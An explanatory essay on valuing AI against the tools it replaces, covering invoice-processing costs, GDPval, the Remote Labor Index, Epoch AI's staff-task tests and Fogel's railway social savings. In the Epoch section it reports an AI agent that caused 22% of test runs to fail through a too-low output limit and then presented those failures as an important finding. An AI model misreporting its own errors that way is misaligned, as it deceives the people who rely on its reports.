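# Measuring the Value of AI Against Existing Tools Rather Than Human Performance

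## What does it mean to measure AI against the tools it replaces?

Researchers usually judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing it with people. They give the system and a group of people the same tasks and compare the scores. A baseline is whatever the system is compared with, so a human baseline is people's measured performance on those tasks. Human parity is a result in which graders judge the AI's output to be as good as people's. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine learning researchers treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats the human baseline. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from professional jobs, applies the same comparison to office work.

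A firm that adopts AI needs to compare it with the incumbent, which is the firm's existing way of getting the work done. The incumbent may be a program, a person using a program, last year's AI model, or nothing at all if the firm has decided to do without the work. The gain over the incumbent is the improvement in cost, time or quality from switching to AI. This gain can be far smaller than the AI's advantage over a person working by hand. In some cases, though, comparing AI with people hides a real gain.

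### The possible baselines

Unaided people are the easiest baseline to describe, but they are among the rarest to find at work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing AI against human mental abilities, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They get the same instructions, response format and access to external tools as the AI. Equal access to tools makes the comparison fair, but if the AI has no spreadsheet, the people have none either, and few employed accountants work without one.

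*A person with current software* is normally a stronger baseline, and how much stronger depends on working conditions that researchers tend to leave out of their reports. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated the participants' time limit and only one stated their screen resolution.

In much of science, AI is competing with *software alone*, because a statistical model or a simulation produces the result. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) collected 2,507 published comparisons between AI and older methods of analysis across 27 disciplines, and the results differed sharply by theType of method AI was compared with. Against traditional statistics, such as logistic regression, AI performed better but used more computing in 59.6% of cases, and performed worse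 while using more computing in 23.6%. Against scientific computing, which covers simulations and equation solvers, AI used less computing but performed worse in 44.8% of cases, and performed better with less computing in 41.1%. One neural network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave signals about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but its average error was 22%, compared with 18% for the standard method. Whether that is an advance depends on whether the astronomer needs speed or accuracy more.

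Differences between incumbent tools do not fully explain AI's results in these data. AI was better and cheaper in 38.3% of comparisons in Earth and space science but only 21.7% in physical modelling, although the two fields have almost the same mix of incumbents. The sample includes only comparisons that researchers chose to run and publish, and its costs cover computing but not staff time.

For many programmers, the tool a new AI system would replace is now an earlier AI system. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that developers declined to join a trial because they did not want to work without AI. These developers no longer choose between AI and coding by hand, so comparing the two does not reflect their options.

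The last possibility is that *nobody was doing the task*. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, the company's model, would not have happened otherwise, including data dashboards, tedious documentation and speculative experiments. The figure is self-reported by people with unusually early access to the tools, but the category matters beyond one company. AI can't save time on work that nobody would otherwise have done.

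### One firm's invoices

Suppose a firm processes 100,000 invoices a year. Having a clerk type in every invoice by hand costs $5 per invoice. With template software, someone marks where the date and total appear on each supplier's layout, the program reads those fields, and a clerk handles the invoices that fit no template. This costs $1.20 per invoice. An AI model that reads any layout, with a person checking its output, costs $0.90 per invoice.

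| Method | Cost per invoice | Cost per year | Yearly saving from switching to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, by hand | $5.00 | $500,000 | $410,000 |
| Template software, clerk for exceptions | $1.20 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| AI with human checking | $0.90 | $90,000 | – |

Both savings are calculated correctly. But if the firm already uses templates, the AI would save it only $30,000, because it already saved the other $380,000 by buying the older software. The difference decides whether the purchase makes sense. If installing the AI costs $60,000, the project pays for itself in under two months when compared with hand work, but takes two years when compared with the templates.

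The costs in the table are invented, but their order of magnitude is realistic. APQC's *Total cost to perform the process "process accounts payable (AP)" per invoice* gives a median of $6.00 in a sample of 4,821 companies, and Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) gives an average of $9.84. Both samples include firms with and without automation, so neither figure is the cost of fully manual processing.

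Many firms still do the work by hand, as at the top of the table. IBM, which sells automation software, cites a 2025 survey by the Institute of Financial Operations and Leadership in which 27% of organisations relied entirely on manual data entry. If those firms have the $5 cost, all the others have the $1.20 cost, and each handles the same number of invoices, the average gain from AI is about $1.33 per invoice. That is roughly a third of the gain measured against manual work alone, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the firms that had automated nothing. This is a rough estimate, and probably too high, because firms with many invoices have had the most reason to automate already.

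A firm that goes straight from typing invoices by hand to using AI saves $4.10 an invoice, but it could have saved $3.80 of that years ago by buying template software. In *Where's the holistic AI productivity data?*, the web developer Rachel Andrew asks how firms can justify the cost of AI for office work in general if they could have had a similar bump in productivity by teaching more people to automate tasks with existing tools or simple code.

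Two answers are defensible, depending on the purpose. Someone forecasting the firm's costs should compare AI with what the firm does now, which gives a gain of $4.10. Someone asking how much of the improvement is due to AI should compare it with the next best technology, as economic historians do when they calculate a "social saving", which gives a gain of $0.30. But the next best technology must be priced for the firm in question. A business with 2,000 suppliers who each send a handful of invoices might spend more on making templates than it would save by using them. That business never had a $1.20 option, so most of the $4.10 gain is due to AI that needs no templates.

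### Where comparing with existing spending misses the gain

So far, a stronger baseline has only made AI look less valuable. Now suppose a firm would pay up to $40 to have a contract reviewed before signing, because the review would reduce its risk. A lawyer charges $300, so the firm signs without a review. When AI can do the job for $5, the firm buys the review and is $35 better off.

A comparison with the lawyer gives a saving of $295, more than eight times too high, because the firm was never going to spend $300. An analyst who searched the firm's legal budget for savings would make the opposite mistake and find nothing at all. If the quality of the work is the same either way, one rule covers both this case and the invoices:

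gain = (the value of the task or the cost of the old method, whichever is lower) − the cost of AI

For the invoices, the old method's cost of $1.20 is lower than the value of the work, because a firm has to process its bills and would pay well over that amount to do so. For the contract, the value of the work is lower than the old method's cost. If AI costs more than either the old method or the value of the work, the firm does not adopt it and the gain is zero.

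The same reasoning helps explain why workers report larger gains in speed than in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as too slow. A dashboard that takes a researcher one hour with AI and would have taken ten without it counts as a tenfold speed-up. If she would have spent at most two hours on it, her gain is worth one hour, not nine. Both sets of answers are self-reported estimates, and in METR's own trial in early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

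Human performance can also be the wrong baseline for judging quality. McNeilly, in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, argues that people should judge AI against the best human option available in the situation, and often the expert in the benchmark is not available. In a hypothetical dispute over a tenant's deposit, a solicitor would get 95 out of 100 such cases right, an AI model 80, and the free leaflet the tenant would otherwise rely on 40. The model falls well short of human parity, but for a tenant who cannot afford a solicitor, it doubles the chance of a correct answer. McNeilly's rule would have to include non-human options to cover this case, since the best affordable alternative is a leaflet. A tenant who could have paid for the solicitor but uses the model instead gets less reliable advice, and has to weigh that against the saved fee.

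### Absolute and comparative advantage

A human-parity result covers one task and leaves out what else the machine or person could be doing. Economists say that a worker or machine has an absolute advantage in a task if it gets more done in an hour, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less other work to get the same amount done. David Ricardo formalised the idea of comparative advantage in 1817. An essay on the economics website Econlib illustrates it with a master weaver who is faster than his apprentice at everything. The master still leaves the bobbin winding to the apprentice, because each hour he spends winding is an hour away from the loom.

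Suppose the invoice firm has one clerk, one server running an AI model, and two kinds of work: reading invoices and settling disputes with suppliers.

| | Invoices read in an hour | Or disputes settled in an hour | Invoices given up for each dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on one server | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Clerk | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The AI has the absolute advantage in both tasks. But in the time it takes to settle one dispute, the AI could read 20 invoices and the clerk only five, so the clerk has the comparative advantage in disputes. If there are four disputes to settle in an hour and the AI takes them, it has time left to read 320 invoices and the clerk reads 20, for a total of 340. If the clerk takes them, the AI reads 400. The firm gets 60 more invoices read by giving the disputes to the clerk, even though the AI settles them faster.

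The example depends on the server being busy. If the firm can rent a second one for $4 an hour, four more disputes take it twelve minutes and cost 80 cents. The clerk keeps the comparative advantage, but the firm has no reason to pay an ordinary wage for it. The Econlib essay acknowledges this danger, citing a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the computing needed to replicate a worker's skills. The essay still predicts that computing will stay scarce, partly because transistors are approaching the size of an atom. That reason is weak, because the essay also reports that the cost of running a model of GPT-3.5's ability fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, and transistors did not shrink nearly enough in two years to account for it.

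When choosing a baseline, it matters that being better at a task does not settle whether a firm will, or should, give that task to AI. The decision also depends on the price of the computing and the other work that computing could do.

### So-so technologies

Restrepo and the economist Daron Acemoglu use the term "so-so technology" for automation that is just good enough to replace workers but little cheaper or better than they were. Acemoglu's own examples are supermarket self-checkouts and automated telephone menus (World Economic Forum, 2020). At a self-checkout, customers do the scanning without pay, so part of the shop's saving comes from their time.

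Marginal Revolution's *Beware the Mediocre Robots!* (2019) argues that a machine slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces displaces as much labour as a far cheaper one, but creates much less wealth to pay for new work. Suppose a firm pays $10 in wages for a task. A machine that does it for $9 and one that does it for $1 both remove the whole $10 from the wage bill, but the first saves $1 and the second saves $9. The savings go to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit, and they spend the money on other things that people have to make.

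A system that has just reached human quality, at close to the human price, is almost by definition a so-so technology. A benchmark score without a cost cannot distinguish it from a system that offers the same quality at a hundredth of the price. Even a low price doesn't show that AI adds much value if existing software has already captured most of the saving. In the invoice firm, AI is 82% cheaper than hand work but only 30 cents cheaper than the existing software.

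The usual measure of productivity for a whole economy is total factor productivity (TFP), the output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a supermarket replaces its cashiers with machines that cost nearly as much to run, sales per employee jump but TFP barely changes, because the shop uses about as many resources as before. Many forecasts of AI's economic effect try to predict TFP, and in the task-based formula behind some of them, overestimating the saving per task directly inflates the predicted growth rate.

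AI may do better than the supermarket's machines if it is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) treats it as widely accepted that AI is such a technology, and adds that these technologies need heavy spending on intangibles before measured productivity rises. Comparing AI with the tool it replaces on today's tasks would then measure only the early part of the gain. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argued that a fixation on matching humans draws attention away from AI that enables people to do things they never could before. For those things, there is no existing tool to compare AI with.

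### When the incumbent is a person

Comparing AI with people is still right when a person does the work now and no software could take over most of it, because the person is then the incumbent. Taxi driving is a clear example. Kulveit and colleagues, who want the field to spend much more effort on testing humans and AI together, accept that a self-driving car needs rigorous testing on its own. The incumbent in this case is a working driver with satellite navigation and automatic braking, and a buyer needs to know that driver's cost as well as the accident rate.

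The comparison changes again when AI advises a person who stays in charge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the standalone value of an AI system's information, v(A), from its marginal value given what the human already knows, v(A | H). The marginal value is how much better the person decides with the AI than without it. A model that reads a scan as well as a radiologist has a high v(A). But if it picks up the same signs the radiologist would have seen anyway, v(A | H) is close to zero, and a better model may not help if it improves only on that shared information. A less accurate model that catches what radiologists tend to miss could be worth more to the hospital, even though it would rank lower when each model is tested against a radiologist.

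Human-parity scores overstate the value AI adds to the extent that firms have already replaced manual work with a cheaper alternative that AI only slightly improves on. They understate it where the work was not being done, or where people who needed an expert had only a leaflet. Both situations exist, so whether the scores overstate the effect of deploying AI on balance depends on how common and how large each one is, across tasks and across an economy.

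## What do human-parity benchmarks measure?

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its software had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018), bilingual raters scored translations one sentence at a time. The team declared parity because the software's scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translators.

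Two other groups disputed the result within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare the human and machine translations. The translators saw no significant difference in accuracy when they judged isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they judged whole articles, partly because they could then see the machine translating the same name differently from one sentence to the next. Toral and colleagues (2018) noticed that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them simpler to translate back. The human translators did better than the machine on text that Chinese journalists had written.

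The machine's output was the same throughout, but the verdict depended on who graded it, how much text they saw and where the text came from. Many translation agencies already paid translators to correct drafts from older software, so they also wanted to know whether the new drafts would need less correcting. A comparison with a professional translator could not show this, and the much larger benchmarks that followed have the same limitation.

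### How GDPval compares AI with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, covers 44 occupations. These are the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to write a quote for a client, using a price spreadsheet and some international standards available online.

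Each task consists of a request, often some reference files, and the expert's finished product. An AI model gets the request and the files and produces its own version. Another expert from the same occupation sees both versions without labels and says which is better, or calls a tie. The researchers graded 220 of the tasks this way, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect (Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name). Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

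In the first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI. The model won 60% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. Graders therefore preferred its work more than twice as often as the expert's, which is well past parity, since two equally good experts would each win about half of the untied comparisons. A score of 74% does not mean that AI could do 74% of anyone's job or save 74% of its cost.

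### From win rate to saving

By the crudest measure, GPT-5 finished the GDPval tasks 90 times as fast as the experts and 474 times as cheaply. This counts every output as finished work, whether or not it was any good. Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out the saving for a firm that checks what it gets. In the simplest version, an expert gives the task to the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task from scratch if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

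M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time an expert needs to review its work, w is the share of comparisons the model wins outright, and H is the time the expert would need without the model. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and won 39% of comparisons, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert saves 44 minutes out of 404. The cost per task falls from $361 to about $307.

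| Model | Win rate | Speed-up if nobody checks | Speed-up with one attempt | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

In the paper's main scenario, the expert can ask the model for new versions before giving up and doing the task herself. The last column shows what happens if she keeps asking until one is good enough. GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table but the only one that slows the expert down, because its work so seldom passes the review. With these averages, a model has to win more than 28% of comparisons for a single attempt to save time. Even a model that won every comparison would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, since somebody would still spend 109 minutes reading its work.

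The same formula can roughly convert the 2026 scores into speedups. If GPT-5.2 Pro was as quick as GPT-5 and its work took as long to review, its 60% win rate would make the expert about 1.5 times as fast. That is a real improvement on 1.12, but a much smaller speedup than "better than experts" suggests.

Some of the paper's assumptions make AI look worse than it is. In the formula, the expert redoes every task that the model did not win, including ties and narrow losses. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, they rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. They thought most of the others were usable, and some better than the human version. A firm that accepts usable work would redo at most 18% of tasks, and its expert would be about 2.2 times as fast. The calculation also omits the time most firms spend checking human work.

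Other assumptions favor the AI. Models win most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks get longer, so they fail more on the tasks where they could save the most time. The published speed-ups can be reproduced from the overall averages, which don't show this pattern. The paper also leaves out the cost of the worst mistakes, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. About 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs contained such mistakes, and a few of these could cancel the savings from many good outputs. None of these adjustments brings the result close to 90.

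### Freelance projects and cluttered folders

Two other benchmarks test AI on paid work, with very different results. For the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly through Upwork. They kept 240 projects, including animations, product designs, architectural drawings and data analysis. The freelancers also reported what they had charged and how long the work had taken. An AI agent gets the client's original brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if they judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

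APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its 480 tasks come with folders full of irrelevant files and half-finished projects, as in a real office. Brand and Burnham point out that the makers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so it is unclear how typical they are. An AI grader checks each answer against a list of facts prepared in advance, not against a person's work, so a score of 100% would mean that every answer met its list in full. Working out what score amounts to human parity would require grading bankers and lawyers against the same lists.

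| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | What counts as success | Average human time | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts, modelled on their own work | A grader prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | 7 hours | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | Evaluators find the AI's work as good as the freelancer's | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | The answer matches a list of facts | 2 hours | 30% |

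GDPval and the RLI both use professionals as the baseline, but GDPval is mostly research and writing, while most RLI projects need video, images or 3D models, at which AI was much weaker. In February, a forecaster who looked only at GDPval would have thought that AI had overtaken professionals, and one who looked only at the RLI, that it could do almost nothing.

The RLI score has since risen tenfold. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) cites figures from Anthropic that put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3% in November, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at about 21%.

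The projects seem to be the same, since each of these rates corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240 (41.3% is 99), but the test conditions changed. In the first evaluations, the agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. Some of the rise from 4% to 15.8% comes from these better conditions. Even so, Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% in July with the same software and time limit, though on a smaller budget.

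GDPval scores need a similar check because there is a second version of the benchmark. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, which uses only the 220 public tasks and has an AI model compare the outputs of different AI systems. Brand and Burnham note that it includes no human work, so a high rank shows that a model beats other models but doesn't directly show how it compares with experts.

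### What an attempt costs

An automation rate doesn't include the price of using the AI, which can determine whether a client should use it. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. The average RLI project had cost its client about $600. At a success rate of 15.8%, a client who tried Fable 5 first on every project would avoid about $95 in freelancers' fees per attempt, so the attempts would have to cost less than $95 on average to be worth making, even if checking the results were free. At the November success rate of 41.3%, the limit rises to about $248. But half of the projects cost $200 or less, and on a $200 project that rate justifies spending only about $83.

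These sums are based on the assumption that AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This looks reasonable because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, and longer projects generally cost more.

Mazeika and colleagues include one measure that takes costs into account, "autoflation". For each project, they take the cheaper of the freelancer and an AI agent that completed the work, then calculate how far the total bill for all 240 projects falls. This is close to the gain over the incumbent, here the freelancer. But it overstates that gain because, when an agent fails, the formula uses the freelancer's price and leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempt, as if the client had known in advance which projects to give to AI. Their simpler measure, "dollars earned", credits the AI with the freelancer's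 full fee for each success and subtracts no costs.

Benchmark scores also don't reflect changes in price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than for the previous version, at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. A price cut makes every successful project more profitable for the client but doesn't change the automation rate. The new price may still be too high for cheap work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that many tasks already cannot justify paying for Fable 5.2. They criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP, and built their benchmark around fields where they expect the best models to be worth the money, such as chip design and drug-related biology research.

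### People with ordinary software

Patwardhan and colleagues compare AI with "unaided" experts, meaning experts without an AI model. An expert who hands in a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing has used spreadsheet or design software, and the 404 minutes already reflect the time this software saves. The same is true of the RLI's freelancers, who delivered 3D models and edited video, so both baselines are people with tools.

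For most RLI projects, an even better reason to accept the baseline is that a real client paid the freelancer. That client could have bought a stock animation, used a template or done without, but decided the freelancer was worth the fee, so the freelancer was the incumbent at the time. This argument weakens as AI improves. A client with the same brief today could first try the previous generation of AI models, in which case the freelancer's fee is no longer the right price to compare with.

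GDPval's baseline is less secure, because its experts wrote tasks to be done once, from scratch. A medical equipment maker that sends out quotes every week probably has a program that fills in the prices, or at least last week's quote to copy from. If such shortcuts cut the expert's time from 404 minutes to 290, the time saved by trying GPT-5 once, w × H − M − R, becomes 0.39 × 290 − 113.5, or about zero. An existing tool that cuts the expert's time by 28% therefore eliminates the gain. At a win rate of 60%, the same tool reduces the saving from about 129 minutes to about 60. These figures assume that the quicker human version is just as good and that the AI's work takes as long to review as before.

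GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software. This makes the benchmark easier to run, but these are some of the tasks for which people are most likely to use a specialised program already. A high GDPval score is therefore weak evidence about whether AI would be useful for them.

GDPval's cost formula also omits the work of putting AI to use. The benchmark's prompts contain all the context the model needs, but the formula doesn't count the time spent writing them. When the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. A manager has to brief a human employee too, so only the extra time counts. But a single attempt by GPT-5 saves 44 minutes, so a manager who spends 45 minutes longer briefing the model than she would briefing a colleague loses the gain. Firms also have to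 connect the model to their files, set permissions and train staff, although they can spread that work over many tasks.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Some researchers have tried to get closer to real working conditions by testing AI on tasks from their own jobs. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave AI three tasks that he and his colleagues had done and judged each result by whether he would use it.

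In the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. It produced a working site, but many of the predictions were wrong and some features were missing. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying and formatting. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, copied the main text to the newsletter but made up the footnotes.

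All three attempts failed, and Ho gave each task a 5–10% chance of success by the end of 2026. The article shows why quality scores are such a poor guide to savings. It was readable, and a grader might have given it a respectable mark, but if the author throws the draft away, he has lost the time he spent on forty comments.

Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Six models each received 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees.

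Hong and her co-authors regard 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The missing 35% also included some of the hardest parts. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the test runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and someone who fixed only the write-up would have missed the mistake.

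The 65% score does leave out the one task on which Epoch was demonstrably gaining from AI. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If researchers remove tasks as soon as AI can do them, the average covers only the remaining tasks and can stay low even as AI saves more work.

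In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models again, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for employees, although those two lead Epoch's own index of general AI capabilities.

Epoch's standard is stricter than GDPval's and much closer to the decision an employer makes before handing over a task completely. But it still compares AI with human performance, and it is pass-or-fail, so six models that all fail could differ a great deal in how much time they save. An employee who starts from a draft that meets 65% of the requirements might finish in half the usual time, or might take longer than usual. To find out, Epoch would have to time its staff with and without the drafts.

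### A warning before adoption

Benchmark developers have a good answer to some of this criticism, which is that they are trying to anticipate AI's effects. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that adoption rates and GDP figures show a technology's effects only after they have occurred. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread because firms and regulators had to change how they worked. Testing directly what AI can do gives governments and workers some notice. A human baseline is practical for this purpose because it can stay fixed, while the incumbent tool differs from firm to firm and changes every few months. The RLI's climb from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year would be much harder to see if the baseline had also changed.

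Epoch AI doubts that GDPval works well even as a warning, because models reached parity with its experts within months of its release while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Ho attributes this to the need for clean, self-contained tasks that researchers can grade quickly and often. But a warning can come years before the event, so a few months of muted effects can't show that it was false. They do show that readers can't use the score to predict when the effects will arrive, or how much money they will be worth, without knowing how much work the tasks leave out and what firms would have to spend to use AI.

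Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as progress continues on all three benchmarks, mainly by letting people delegate isolated tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking. This falls short of full automation and fits the GDPval cost figures, in which review time soon becomes the largest item.

The human baseline can also be replaced. The GDPval paper points out that its evaluation could use the output of increasingly strong models in place of the expert's work and still measure win rates. The RLI already compares agents with one another as well as with freelancers. An equipment maker that uses GPT-5 to draft its quotes would find it more useful to compare those drafts with a newer model's than to compare either model with an account manager. The firm would still need to know how long each draft takes to check and how much the newer model costs.

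## How do economists value a new technology against the old one?

Economic historians had to choose a baseline of this kind in the 1960s, when they argued about how much railways had contributed to the American economy. Most of them thought the country could hardly have settled its West or built its industry without trains. They had good evidence that trains had overtaken boats in carrying freight. In the early 1850s, boats carried six times as much freight as railways, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats.

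Robert Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, replied that the railways' victory over boats proved very little. He imagined a Chicago merchant who makes nine cents on a bushel of wheat. If shipping the bushel by rail costs two cents less than by boat, the merchant's profit rises by 22%, so he stops using boats. If every merchant does the same, the boats lose all the wheat traffic, but the country saves only $3.3 million a year out of an income of about $12 billion. A small difference in cost can move all the traffic, so the spread of a technology is weak evidence of its value.

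### Railways against wagons and boats

Fogel's own measure was the social saving, the extra cost society would bear if it did the same work with the next best technology:

social saving = (unit cost with the old technology − unit cost with the new) × quantity carried by the new

Fogel's 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, made the method famous, but the clearest example is in his 1962 article. That example covers the wheat, corn, beef and pork that merchants shipped from Midwestern cities to the East and South in 1890. Fogel chose a late year because the railways had become steadily more efficient, so a small saving in 1890 would mean that earlier savings had been small too.

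He first compared railroads with wagons, the wrong baseline, to show how much the choice of baseline mattered. Hauling a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than one cent by rail. Merchants shipped 12.7 million tons of wheat and corn. If the average journey was 900 miles, moving it all by wagon would have cost an extra $2.86 billion. Adding livestock and road maintenance brings the total to about $4 billion, more than a third of gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP).

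Without railroads, merchants would have sent wheat from Chicago to New York by boat, not by wagon. All the Midwestern cities in the study stood on navigable water, and boats charged 0.139 cents to carry a ton of grain one mile, compared with 0.434 cents for the mix of rail and water that merchants actually used. Water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles compared with 926 by rail, but the freight bill for the whole trade would still have been $38 million lower by boat.

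Merchants paid more for trains because boats had other costs, which Fogel estimated one by one.

| Extra cost of using boats in 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Larger stocks, to allow for slow boats and winter closures | 48 |
| Wagons to towns away from the water | 20 |
| Canals and river works that taxpayers had funded | 18 |
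| **Social saving of the railways** | **70** |

The largest item, which historians had treated as impossible to price, was the cost of relying on slow boats and on water routes that closed for about five months a year. Fogel reasoned that eastern merchants could have coped by storing more food, at most half a year's shipments, worth $297 million. At 6% interest, the money tied up in that stock would have cost $18 million a year, and storage would have cost about $30 million. A firm could likewise price the faults of its present software by finding the cheapest way to cope with them.

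A saving of $70 million is 0.6% of GNP. Fogel rounded it up to about 1% and calculated that losing that much would have set the economy back by about three months. Measured against wagons instead, the same trains carrying the same food look nearly 60 times as valuable.

The 1964 book added the shorter journeys between farms and nearby markets, where boats were often no help. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), a review of the method, reports that about 85% of Fogel's total came from replacing wagons, although boats would have covered most of the miles. Another historian, Albert Fishlow, found that the main lines produced only 8% of the social saving in his own estimate, because they followed routes that already had good canals. So the busiest railways were not the most valuable. *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) found the same pattern across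 countries, with railways saving a lot where the alternative was a road but little where boats already ran. Among the invoice firms, too, most of the average gain from AI came from those that had automated nothing.

### Why the saving is an upper bound

Fogel extended his results to all freight, though not to passengers, and estimated the railways' social saving at 4.7% of GNP. He meant this as an upper bound, because the formula assumes that people would have shipped exactly the same goods at the old price. Without railways, they would have shipped less, and farmers would have grown more food near the eastern cities.

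Suppose a firm pays $10 a page for translation and buys 100 pages a month. When the price falls to $2, it buys 500 pages, so it still spends $1,000 a month. The social saving is $8 × 500, or $4,000 a month, four times the firm's monthly spending. This overstates the gain because it counts a full $8 for each of the 400 extra pages. The firm did not think those pages were worth $10 each, or it would have bought them before. Some were worth $9 to it and some barely $2, so its gain on each ranges from $7 to almost nothing.

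Economists call the correct figure the consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for each unit and what they paid. The rule for the contract review gives the same result because it counts the value of the task or the cost of the old method, whichever is lower. Fogel's formula always uses the cost of the old method, even when the task is worth less.

The size of the error depends on how far the price falls and how strongly buyers respond. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. The translation firm has an elasticity of −1 because it spends the same amount at any price. At that elasticity, the true gain is the social saving multiplied by ln(r) / (r − 1), where r is the old price divided by the new one. For the firm, r is 5, so the gain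 is about 40% of $4,000, or about $1,600.

| Old price ÷ new price | True gain as a share of the social saving, elasticity −1 | Elasticity −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |

Leunig applies the general version of this formula to passenger trains in England and Wales in 1865. Stagecoaches had cost at least eight times as much, and the elasticity of demand was −1.3 by one estimate. With these figures, the social saving is about 4.5 times the consumer surplus. Fogel later accepted the criticism and found that an elasticity of −1 would cut his agricultural estimate by 28%.

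The error could be far larger for AI, because some comparisons with human costs show very large savings, such as 474-fold on GDPval when nobody checks GPT-5's work. If demand had an elasticity of −1 over that whole range, multiplying the cost difference by the number of tasks people now give to AI would overstate the gain about 77 times.

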